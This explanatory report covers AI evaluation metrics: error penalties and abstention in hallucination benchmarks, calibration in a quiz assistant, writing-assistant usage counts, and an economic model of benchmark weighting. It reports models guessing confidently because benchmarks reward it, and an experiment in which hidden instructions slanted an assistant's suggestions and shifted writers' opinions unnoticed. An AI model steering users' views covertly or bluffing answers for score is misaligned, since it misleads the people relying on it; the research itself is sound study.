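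Penalizing errors is an old idea that some school exams use. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. The first is to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the situation, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and a model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been given. The second is to use stated penalties in the well-known benchmarks, because they argue that a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

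They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy on the ordinary test for all four models, from 71% to 61% in Gemini's case. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. Whether a developer kept the safeguard would therefore have depended on which score they used.

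Using the safeguard also led to a higher score when the researchers deducted a point for each error without telling the models, so this experiment is clearer evidence for penalizing errors than for telling models about the penalty. The argument for telling them is that the same model can then guess freely in an exam and hold back when errors are harmful.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

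One prominent test already uses a penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The instructions tell the model that it is better to decline than to answer wrongly, and the score is:

score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

AA-Omniscience adds 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts 1 for an error, and gives 0 when a model declines to answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first of 36 models with 4.8 on a scale from -100 to 100. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

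Scores have risen a lot since then. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67. It gets 79% of questions right, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and either declines the other 9% or so or gets them partly right. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores.

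Whether 67 is good enough depends on how serious an error is. A user who wants an answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right should deduct 9 points per error, which would give the same answers a score of about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if the instructions stated that penalty, so its score under that rule could differ. But the calculation shows that a model can lead the ranking and still make too many mistakes for some uses.

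Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get fully right, including those it declined to answer. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%. Fable 5.2 leads on the overall score and is right more often than any other model, but its scores imply a hallucination rate above 50%. Gemini 4 is much more likely to decline when it can't answer correctly.

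The hallucination rate can be misleading by itself. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to all the questions it now declines or gets partly right, and still made the same mistakes, users would be better off, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100% because every answer that wasn't right would be wrong. A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly everything. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

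*Know2Guess* (2026) addresses this by reporting two kinds of declining separately, much as a reliance study separates over-reliance from under-reliance. Productive abstention is declining a question the model should decline, and unnecessary abstention is declining one it should answer. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered, and it got a higher overall score. These are small open models, but the same two rates would be useful for any assistant.

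Tests that penalise errors still carry little weight in the best-known combined scores. Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult questions that gives credit only for right answers. The balance has moved towards accuracy since an earlier version, in which VentureBeat reports that the two AA-Omniscience measures counted equally, at 6.25% each.

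Some tests of professional work penalise errors in a different way. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, even a document that meets every requirement gets no credit if it contains a serious hallucination. This rule encourages leaving out doubtful claims, but it does less to encourage declining a whole task, since a document with no credit scores no worse than a missing one.

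### Objections to error penalties

Stating a penalty only helps if models respond to it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models, using the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% had almost no effect (−0.8 percentage points).

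Without the extra line, some of the decisions were inconsistent with the rule. A model that declines a question when the required confidence is 50% should also decline it when the requirement is 90%. One version's decisions on up to 40% of the questions could not have come from applying the rule consistently. Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, but their decisions still barely changed with the threshold.

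Larger models do better. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering hard questions as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty.

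Results also depend on how the tester words the rule. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to ask for help when their confidence fell below a threshold. A prompt used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which asked for help less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Thirteen of 20 other prompts got Gemma to ask for help more than 80% of the time at the highest threshold. A low score on an open-rubric test may therefore reflect an unsuitable prompt as well as poor judgement.

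The argument about incentives is simple arithmetic, and it still holds. A penalty gives developers a reason to build models that decline at the right time, but it doesn't produce such models by itself. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, makes the same point. Even when the rule rewards declining, a model may lack a good estimate of its chances of answering correctly. Developers could leave the decision to separate software that compares the model's confidence with the threshold. Moon tried this, and it worked well when the software had been adjusted on similar questions. When the software had been adjusted on a different set of questions, it did worse at the 75% threshold than telling the model that it could abstain.

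Another objection is that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that a test with no stated penalty is closer to ordinary use. An assistant drafting a job letter has to infer that an invented qualification is worse than a clumsy phrase. They also acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and declined leaves out useful replies such as "I would guess 2019, but check".

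Some researchers attribute hallucination more to other causes, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two. One is a mathematical proof that no language model can be correct on every possible input, which would mean that developers can only reduce hallucination, not eliminate it. The case for penalising confident errors seems compatible with this, because a model that can't always be correct can still decline to answer more often. The other is training on human ratings, which tend to favour agreement. This limits the proposal more seriously, because a benchmark could penalise confident errors while users' ratings continued to reward them.

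### A quiz assistant that cut its hedges

QANTA 2026, a competition for quiz-playing AI systems, shows how calibration and reliance can favor different designs. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes the system that led the competition's ranking. In one part of the contest, the system receives clues one at a time and decides when to answer. In the other, it advises a human captain, who makes the final choice.

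When the system answers on its own, it loses half a point for a wrong answer. By the formula above, answering raises its expected score when confidence exceeds 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. Das and Provath set their threshold at 90%, partly because waiting brings more clues. They had also found that the model's confidence was unreliable, and that answers with 80% to 85% confidence often changed as more clues arrived.

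Even the 90% threshold didn't fully solve this. In the competition, the system answered 94.2% of the questions, and 72.5% of those answers were correct. If every answer met the threshold, the stated confidence was on average at least 17.5 percentage points too high. Das and Provath describe the confidence figures as an aid to decisions, not as formally calibrated probabilities.

While building the advisory part, the developers noticed that captains were less willing to use long or hedged answers, so they had the system give a short answer, a brief reason and a confidence figure. This version got 89.1% of the individual question parts right and scored 88.2% for calibration. Captains adopted its recommendation 33.8% of the time.

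Cutting the hedges was reasonable if they appeared on nearly every answer, because a constant warning is as uninformative as saying "60%" about everything. It was riskier if they appeared mainly on doubtful answers, because Steyvers and colleagues found that readers respond strongly to such wording, and a captain in a hurry may overlook a number. Das and Provath don't report how often hedged answers were wrong, or how much adoption rose after the change.

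The low adoption rate suggests that captains ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. If adoption and accuracy refer to the same recommendations, captains passed over at least 55 right answers in every 100 recommendations, though they may already have known some of those answers. Reporting adoption separately for right and wrong answers would show whether firmer wording made captains accept more of the good advice, more of the bad, or both.

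## What writing assistants count and what the counts miss

The developers of the quiz system could see how often captains adopted its advice. Developers of writing assistants have a similar measure, the acceptance rate, which is the share of displayed suggestions that the user inserts. Software can easily log it for every user, along with how many words people accept and how many they keep. These counts track what happens to the suggestions, but they are much less useful for learning whether the writer's opinions, style or sense of ownership change along the way.

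### How software counts suggestions

*CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) shows what a writing assistant has to log. Its dataset records 63 people writing 830 stories and 615 argumentative essays with GPT-3. They pressed Tab to request suggestions in an editor that Rismani and colleagues later adapted for job letters. The log contains every keystroke, cursor movement, request and choice, with the time and a copy of the text at that moment.

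On average, writers accepted a suggestion after 72.3% of their requests. Each request produced five suggestions, and the writer could insert only one, so counting every suggestion separately would have given a rate of about 14%. The writers had also asked for the suggestions and been told to collaborate with the system, so an editor that shows suggestions whenever the writer pauses would probably get a much lower rate from the same model.

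The acceptance rate also depends on what people are writing. *Who Wrote this?* (2022) tested ready-made replies to workplace emails. In one group, everyone accepted a suggested reply to a note of thanks, most often "You're welcome!" People were less willing to accept a general reply to an email asking when they would arrive. An assistant's acceptance rate could therefore rise simply because its users were answering more thank-you notes.

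A count of accepted words gives more weight to long suggestions. Like the acceptance rate, it includes text that the writer deletes a moment later. *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023), for example, counts a suggestion as accepted even if the writer later edits or removes it.

Surviving words are the accepted words that remain when the writer finishes. They are harder to count, because common words such as "the" would appear in the text anyway. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI*, looked for runs of ten words that had first appeared in the AI's output and not in the writer's request. This rule is strict. If a writer changes the eighth word of a fifteen-word sentence, none of its six ten-word runs survives, although fourteen of the words do. But when Jo and Raghavan tried shorter runs, and software that compares meaning, the results were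 almost the same (correlations of 0.94 or more).

Edit distance is the smallest number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the suggestion into the writer's final version. Suppose an assistant suggests "I have extensive experience in customer service" and the writer changes it to "I have four years' experience in customer support". That takes two replacements and one insertion, so the edit distance is three. A small distance doesn't mean the suggestion was nearly right. Changing "managed" to "assisted" is one edit, but it may remove a false claim from a cover letter. Edit counts also leave out the effort of rejecting suggestions, as HALIE's metaphor task showed.

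Developers also measure writing speed, often in words per minute, and repeat use, such as the share of writers who return within a week. Repeat use is a poor measure of success for job letters, since an applicant who gets the first job they apply for has no reason to come back.

A higher acceptance rate doesn't always mean that people write less of the text themselves. In CoAuthor, the acceptance rate was 75.7% for stories and 67.6% for essays, but people wrote almost the same share of the final text, 72.7% and 72.5%.

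### What Gmail's developers measured

Smart Compose, which suggests the next few words of an email, is an early example of a very large product that used these counts. The system displays only its best suggestion, and only when its confidence is above a threshold (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *Gmail Smart Compose*). The developers set the threshold based on roughly how often they wanted suggestions to appear. This choice affects the acceptance rate even if the model stays the same, because a higher threshold removes doubtful suggestions.

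Before trying a model on users, the developers tested it on emails that people had already written. They gave it the start of an email and checked whether its suggestion exactly matched the words that came next. For one model the results were:

| Length of suggestion | Exact matches | Average matched words per suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 84.6% | 0.85 |
| 2 words | 51.9% | 1.04 |
| 3 words | 40.3% | 1.21 |
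| 5 words | 31.8% | 1.59 |

The last column multiplies the first two. If people accepted only exact matches, a team seeking a high acceptance rate would suggest one word at a time, and a team seeking many accepted words would suggest five. Real users also accept phrases they would not have written, but this test counts those as failures.

Chen and colleagues improved the suggestions by blending the main model with a small one trained on each user's sent mail. Exact matches rose by about 10% and clicks on suggestions by about 6%, both in relative terms, so a click rate of 30% would have become about 31.8%.

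Google reported that Smart Compose saved users more than a billion characters of typing each week. Gmail had over 1.5 billion users, so this works out at less than one character per user per week, although many of them may not have had the feature. The count also doesn't measure time saved, because it leaves out the time people spend reading the suggestions.

The system's gender bias would have been hard to detect from clicks. When a user wrote about meeting an investor, the system suggested "Did you want to meet him", but for a nurse it suggested "her". A user who was meeting a male investor might well have accepted the suggestion, and the system would have recorded a success. The developers removed every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun, which probably meant users accepted fewer suggestions.

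### Two assistants, three winners

In an invented example, Assistant A shows a writer 100 suggestions. The writer accepts 30 of them, each five words long, and keeps 80% of the words. Assistant B shows 20 suggestions. The writer accepts 12, each 15 words long, and keeps half of the words.

| Count | Assistant A | Assistant B | A way to raise the count without helping the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
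| Acceptance rate | 30% | 60% | Show only the safest suggestions |
| Accepted words | 150 | 180 | Make the suggestions longer |
| Surviving words | 120 | 90 | Suggest stock phrases that nobody bothers to edit |
| Surviving words per suggestion shown | 1.2 | 4.5 | Show a few long blocks of standard text |

B scores higher on acceptance, accepted words, and surviving words per suggestion, while A scores higher on total surviving words. A's writer had to read and reject 70 suggestions, while B's writer rejected only eight but then deleted 90 accepted words. The team can't tell from these counts alone which writer found the work easier.

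The acceptance rate is the easiest of these to raise. Suppose A's team increases the confidence threshold, hiding 60 suggestions, of which the writer would have accepted only six. A now shows 40 suggestions and the writer accepts 24, so its acceptance rate is 60%, the same as B's. Surviving words fall from 120 to 96. The change could still be an improvement, since the writer has 54 fewer unwanted suggestions to read, but it could also hide the unusual sentence that would have helped most.

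A team that wanted more accepted words could make A's suggestions longer, even if writers then had to delete more. The number of surviving words is a better target because it excludes text that writers insert and later delete. But a line such as "Thank you for considering my application" survives mainly because it is harmless, and the writer might have typed it anyway. Words can also survive because the writer never read them carefully.

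Rejected suggestions can be useful too. Lee and colleagues point out that a writer may dismiss the text of a suggestion but use an idea from it. None of the counts in the table would measure that benefit.

### Opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether an assistant's suggestions change what people argue and believe. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned each person to write alone, with an assistant that favoured social media, or with one that criticised it. They used hidden instructions to slant GPT-3's suggestions, which appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused.

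A separate group of 500 people then judged whether each sentence presented social media as good, bad, both or neither. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29 points. This is half the typical spread of scores (0.58), which gives an effect size of 0.5.

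After the writing task, participants answered a survey about their own views. Of those who wrote alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who used the favourable assistant. The effect sizes were smaller than for the posts, at 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

Haste explains only part of the effect. Posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds moved the most, by 0.38 points, but posts by people who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20. Few writers noticed the slant. Among people who probably disagreed with the assistant, 30% said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with only 10% of those who probably agreed with it.

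A developer would have had little warning from the usual counts. People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The developer might reasonably have concluded that writers were using the assistant lightly and thinking for themselves.

The slant was deliberately strong, however, so an ordinary assistant may have a weaker effect. The survey also came soon after the writing task, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone's views were still different a week later.

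In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this influence might work. They interviewed 19 new participants, who watched a replay of their writing session and explained what they had been thinking. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so this part of their evidence isn't independent confirmation.

Many interviewees said suggestions arrived while they were still working out what to say. They stopped thinking about their own next point and considered whether they agreed with the suggested one. If they did, they often accepted it, even when they would not have thought of it themselves. They felt in control because they could always reject or change the text, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant offered.

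The logs fit this description. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues used the pauses of people without an assistant to estimate that suggestions would have been visible to them for 72 seconds. So at least some of the difference was probably time spent reading and judging the suggestions.

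To trace ideas, Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the text into 20 topics, such as loneliness or global connections. If a writer saw at least one suggestion about a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times higher. The odds were still 1.65 times higher in text the writers had typed themselves, an influence that a count of surviving words would miss completely.

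These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions continued what the writer had already typed. Someone who had started writing about loneliness would see more suggestions about it. Comparing the randomly chosen groups avoids this problem. Writers with the critical assistant gave more space to addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

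The interviews also suggest that a rising acceptance rate may be misleading. Two people said they read the first few suggestions carefully, then began to trust the assistant and pressed Tab without reading the whole sentence, which a log would record as growing success. Other interviewees disagreed with a suggestion and wrote a counterargument, so even a rejected suggestion influenced what they wrote about.

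### Ownership and voice

*Parachute* (Shen and Wu, 2023), a collection of measures for writing assistants, measures ownership with the statement "I feel ownership over the final article". It also lists counts such as requests, accepted suggestions and edit distance, and a developer might ask whether these could be used instead.

CoAuthor suggests that the share of a text someone wrote is a weak indicator of how much they feel they own it. After each session, the writers rated their ownership of the text on a five-point scale. The correlation between this rating and the share of the text they had written was 0.3, so the share accounts for only about 9% of the variation in ownership (0.3² = 0.09). The correlation with the amount of editing was 0.1, or about 1% of the variation. Making people edit more is therefore unlikely to make them feel much more ownership. A satisfaction question would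 not have helped much either, since satisfaction had almost no correlation with the writer's share of the text.

Writers can use more AI text and still feel that the work is theirs. In *Who Owns the Text?*, an assistant that imitated the writer's style increased both the amount of AI text and the writer's sense of ownership. Jo and Raghavan found that people who relied heavily on AI drafts for short stories often described the result as their own, because they had directed and adjusted it.

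A writer may feel ownership of a text that no longer sounds like them. Abdulhai and colleagues detected a loss of voice by asking about it separately from ownership, and Malik and Awan measured it with authorship software. Both methods need more than a log of accepted text, because an assistant can influence people's wording even if they don't copy its suggestions.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured this kind of influence. In their experiment, 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. Software then compared each text with the suggestion for that task. Two people writing about the same story will use some of the same words anyway, so the researchers also compared the suggestion with texts by people who had never seen it:

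influence = average similarity after seeing the suggestion − average similarity without seeing it

Similarity in vocabulary, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.108 with the suggestion and 0.093 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Similarity in positive or negative tone more than doubled, from 0.040 to 0.092. Similarity in meaning also rose, but not significantly. The effects came mainly from the task in which people saw a complete answer. When they saw only an outline, only similarity in tone changed significantly. The suggestions didn't reliably save time in either task.

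These results are tentative because the study had so few writers and several measures, but the method would let a developer detect influence that is missed by counting the suggested words left in the final text. Of the 47 participants, 28 said they would have written something different without the suggestion.

Readers may notice changes that the writer doesn't. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines distortion by how readers see the writer and the writer's views, not by how much the text changed. To measure distortion this way, a developer would need to recruit readers as well as writers.

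### Variety across writers

A writing assistant can help each writer and still make different people's writing more alike. Neither a writer nor software can detect this from a single document, so researchers measure variety by collecting many texts written for the same task and calculating how similar they are.

Several earlier experiments found that writing became less varied when people used AI. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that Indian writers who used AI described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms, according to a summary in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024). The same summary cites Padmakumar and He, who found that the loss of variety in essays depended on which model people used.

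Jo and Raghavan suspected that such experiments exaggerate the problem because participants have little reason to stand out. They tested this in a preregistered experiment, which means that they published their hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data. They recruited 200 people in the United States and Britain to write a story of 250 to 350 words. Chance assigned them to four groups of 50, which differed in two ways:

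- Half the participants wrote alone. The others had a chat assistant, GPT-5 mini, beside their text. They had to use it at least once but could ignore everything it wrote.
- Half were told that they were competing against thousands of stories, and that the most original quarter would earn a bonus of $2 to $7. The others were told that they were taking a writing class, and that a story with good organisation and technique would earn $1 or $2.50. Their instructions made clear that creativity would not count.

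Participants had up to five minutes to plan without AI and 20 minutes to write, with five more if the story was the wrong length. In the end, Jo and Raghavan didn't grade the stories and paid everyone a $1 bonus. Participants didn't know this while writing, so it could not have affected what they did.

To measure similarity, software converted each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and compared it with the other 49 stories in its group:

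similarity of one story = average of its similarities to the other 49

Jo and Raghavan used seven versions of this measure, each with different software, and four other measures based on shared or repeated words. The table shows the results for the seven versions and the size of the difference on one popular version, all-MiniLM-L12-v2. A positive difference means the first group's stories were more alike.

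| Groups compared | Difference in similarity | Versions with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI against no AI, both rewarded for quality | +0.062 | 7 of 7 |
| AI against no AI, both rewarded for originality | +0.043 | 5 of 7 |
| Quality against originality, both with AI | +0.023 | 4 of 7 |
| Quality against originality, both without AI | +0.004 | 1 of 7 |

People who used AI wrote more varied stories when they were rewarded for originality than when they were rewarded for quality, but their stories were still less varied than those written without AI. Among people who wrote without AI, the type of reward made almost no difference to variety.

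The evidence that AI reduced variety is stronger than the evidence that the reward restored some of it. The table uses a lenient 10% significance level. At the more usual 5% level, the reward made a significant difference on three of the seven versions with AI and on none without it. Jo and Raghavan also tested only for differences in the direction they had predicted. With AI, two versions moved slightly in the opposite direction.

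The finished stories did not differ significantly between any of the groups on any word-based measure. People had apparently changed the AI's wording enough to hide the resemblance, but the stories were still more alike in content or style. A developer who checked only for repeated phrases would have concluded that the assistant did not affect variety.

Much of the similarity came from the AI's drafts. Of the 100 people with AI, 91 asked for a complete draft at least once. In the originality group, average similarity fell from 0.39 in the first drafts to 0.26 in the finished stories, compared with 0.22 for stories by people who wrote alone for the same reward. Many of the AI drafts began with the narrator waking up somewhere, and the writers then edited them, asked for changes or started again.

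Jo and Raghavan also did an unplanned analysis of how much AI text people kept. Of the 100 people with AI, 37 took less than 20% of their final story from it and 27 took more than 80%. The reward for originality shifted people towards keeping less, but they did not use the assistant less. They spent up to 50% more time writing requests to it than people rewarded for quality.

When writers kept little AI text, their stories were, on most measures, about as varied as stories written without AI, but stories that included a lot of it were much more alike. Writers who kept the most tended to have more experience with AI. Writers chose how much to keep, so other differences between them may explain part of this pattern.

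### Is the tool or the incentive to blame?

The experiment suggests that the assistant and the incentive together made the stories less varied. People who used the assistant wrote less varied stories when they were rewarded for a good grade than when they were rewarded for originality, but the reward made no such difference among people who wrote alone. Most likely, the assistant gave many people similar drafts, and the reward affected how much they changed them.

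The AI tool seems to have mattered more than the reward. On the popular similarity measure, AI raised scores by 0.062 when people were rewarded for quality and by 0.043, about a third less, when they were rewarded for originality. Larger prizes might reduce the effect further, but this experiment can't show by how much.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the instructions, which had one group imagine a crowded competition and the other a class in which creativity didn't count. Asking people to be original might have worked as well as paying them. Jo and Raghavan didn't measure the stories' quality either, so the more varied ones could have been better or worse.

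Outside the laboratory, strong incentives to stand out haven't always kept writing varied. Jo and Raghavan cite evidence that American college admissions essays have become more alike in their surface features since language models spread. Job applicants also compete, but workers on Freelancer.com sent most of their AI drafts within a minute. When applying takes so little effort, sending more letters may look like a better strategy than making one distinctive.

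It would be unfair for a developer to blame lazy users, because the developer decides whether the assistant opens with a finished letter or with questions about the applicant's experience. A team that tries to maximise how much of the assistant's text users keep has a reason to offer the finished letter, because people may keep most of it. In the story experiment, variety fell most when writers kept most of the AI's text.

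### What developers could measure routinely

Ownership and voice are the easiest of the missed effects to measure. The developer could ask one in every hundred writers, when they finish, whether the text sounds like them and feels like their own. Answering would take a few seconds. The people who answer may not be representative, but the developer could still compare answers between versions and check whether ownership falls when writers accept more words.

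Variety is also fairly easy to measure, because software can calculate it from finished texts. A thousand letters make 499,500 pairs, which a computer can compare quickly. Finding a fair baseline is harder. Letters for the same job will resemble each other anyway, so the developer needs comparable letters written without AI. A company that already runs A/B tests could collect them by switching off suggestions for a small random group of users. It could also use that group to test whether the assistant saves time, and to provide the unseen-suggestion baseline that Welzel and Vincent used.

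The main drawback would be less privacy, since software has to process private letters. Smart Compose's developers built their system without anyone on the project reading the underlying emails, and a similarity calculation could be done the same way. Where that isn't acceptable, a company can pay people to write on a set topic. Jo and Raghavan paid their 200 writers about $1,200 in total, including bonuses.

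Developers should be careful about showing such measures to writers. Welzel and Vincent built an editor with bars showing how closely a draft matched the AI's text, and tested it with four students. One tried to lower the bars, while another decided there was room to rely on the AI more. Showing the bars may give writers useful feedback, but it changes the behaviour the developer is trying to measure.

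Effects on opinion are the most expensive to measure, because a log doesn't contain what people believe. They require an experiment with randomly chosen groups and a survey. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed is:

people per group ≈ 16 / (effect size)²

A developer would need about 400 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.2, about the size that Jakesch and colleagues found in their survey. Jakesch and colleagues paid their writers $1.50 each, so two groups would cost about $1,200, before fees and staff time. An ordinary assistant with a milder slant might have half the effect. Detecting that would take four times as many people and cost about $4,800. Testing ten topics would cost about $48,000, and the developer would have to repeat the work when the model changed.

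As an easier first step, the developer could give the assistant the same unfinished texts many times and count which topics and positions it suggests. Bhat and colleagues found that the topics an assistant suggested most often also took up the most space in people's essays. The developer could run this check before every release to identify the topics that deserve a full experiment. To learn whether a change of opinion lasts, the developer would also have to survey the same people again weeks later.

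## Why developers improve what is measured and neglect what is not

A developer could find out for a few thousand dollars whether its writing assistant changes users' opinions. But if no reward signal, launch test or ranking measures this effect, the developer may still not fix it, because the engineers who could do so are working on improving the results that are measured. Economists described this kind of neglect long before chatbots existed, and their model helps predict when rewarding one thing will make another worse.

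### Workers with several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to spend less time on students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests didn't measure.

The opponents' argument depends on teachers having limited time and attention. An hour spent on test skills leaves less time for essays, so economists call the two tasks substitutes. A bonus for test scores may increase a teacher's total effort, but it also moves some effort away from essays. If nobody can measure creative thinking well enough to reward it, the school can still protect it by paying a smaller bonus for test scores.

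Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus, even when part of the work is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without them, a bonus for finishing on time does harm because it gives the builder a reason to hurry. A fixed fee works better, provided the builder is willing to do some careful work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that similar reasoning may explain why a freelance writer earns a fee per word while a staff reporter at the same publication earns a salary.

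The conclusion reverses if the tasks are complements, meaning that work on one makes the other easier. If students who know the basics learn critical thinking more easily, a bonus for basic skills encourages teachers to teach both, and the school should pay a larger bonus.

### From teachers to AI developers

Haupt and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI benchmarks. In their model, a designer decides how much each measure counts towards a published score, and a lab then decides where to put its effort. The model uses these symbols:

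| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The lab's effort on each activity |
| A | How much each activity raises each measure |
| C | What effort costs, including how work on one activity changes the cost of another |
| v | The weight of each measure in the published score |
| w | The value of each measure to society |
| Σ | The random noise in the measures |
| r | How much the lab dislikes risk |

Here a, v and w are lists of numbers, and A, C and Σ are grids of numbers (matrices). A raised T swaps rows and columns, so vᵀ times the measures multiplies each measure by its weight and adds the results. A raised −1 marks the inverse, which undoes multiplication by the original matrix.

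The lab wants a high score, but effort is expensive and noise makes the result a gamble. Its payoff is:

vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv

The first term is the expected score, the second is the cost of effort, and the third is a deduction for risk. The lab's effort doesn't affect the third term, so the lab compares only the first two. It adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to the score. One more unit adds Aᵀv and costs Ca. Setting them equal gives Ca = Aᵀv, and therefore:

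a = C⁻¹Aᵀv

The designer can use this formula to predict how the lab will respond. The expected measures are Aa, which equals AC⁻¹Aᵀv. Haupt and colleagues write M for AC⁻¹Aᵀ, so the expected measures are Mv, and the effort behind them costs ½vᵀMv. The net benefit to society is the value of the improvements, minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk:

wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

At the best weights, a small change in v makes no difference to this total, so Mw − Mv − rΣv = 0. Solving for v gives:

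v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

With a single measure, this becomes v* = xw / (x + rs), where x is how easily the lab can improve the measure and s is the variance of its noise. If there is no noise, the best weight equals w, the measure's value to society. If x, r and s are all 1, it is half that value. Noise matters because a lab can do useful work and see no gain after an unlucky training run, so a lab that dislikes risk needs a larger expected reward to try.

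### A writing assistant with two measures

Suppose a benchmark for letter-writing assistants measures suggestion quality and user control, and society values them equally, so w = (1, 1). Each measure rises from its starting level by one point per unit of effort spent on it and is unaffected by effort on the other, so A is the identity matrix. The cost matrix is C = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], so effort of a₁ on quality and a₂ on control costs ½(a₁² + a₁a₂ + a₂²). The middle term makes the two activities substitutes, since engineers building a better undo button aren't improving the suggestions.

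The inverse of C is [[1.33, −0.67], [−0.67, 1.33]]. If the benchmark rewards quality alone, v = (1, 0) and the lab's effort is (1.33, −0.67). Quality rises, but control falls below its starting level because the lab saves money by neglecting it, for instance by no longer maintaining the box where writers give instructions. Together the two changes are worth 0.67, the same as the effort costs, so society gains nothing from the benchmark. If the lab couldn't save money by letting control decline, its effort would be (1, 0), and control would stay at its starting level.

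If both measures were precise, the designer could set v = (1, 1), and the lab would put 0.67 into each. But control is harder to measure than quality. Suppose its noise has a variance of 1, the quality measure has almost none, and r = 1. Then M + rΣ = [[1.33, −0.67], [−0.67, 2.33]] and Mw = (0.67, 0.67), which gives best weights of (0.75, 0.5). The table compares them with some alternatives:

| Weights (quality, control) | Effort (quality, control) | Net benefit |
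|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.33, −0.67) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.17 |
| (1, 0.5) | (1.00, 0) | 0.38 |
| (0.75, 0.5) | (0.67, 0.17) | 0.42 |

The weight on control falls because rewarding a noisy measure exposes the lab to risk. The weight on quality falls too, although its measure is precise, because each point of weight on quality takes 0.67 units of effort away from control. If quality kept its full weight, a weight of 0.5 on control would only offset that loss, and control would get no effort. Lowering the weight on quality to 0.75 leaves some effort for control and keeps the lab from putting too much effort into quality. The school that paid a smaller bonus for test scores did the same thing.

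Both weights fall as the measure of control gets noisier. If nobody could measure control, the best weights would be 0.5 on quality and 0 on control, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the same result. Control would still decline, but only half as much as it would if quality had its full weight.

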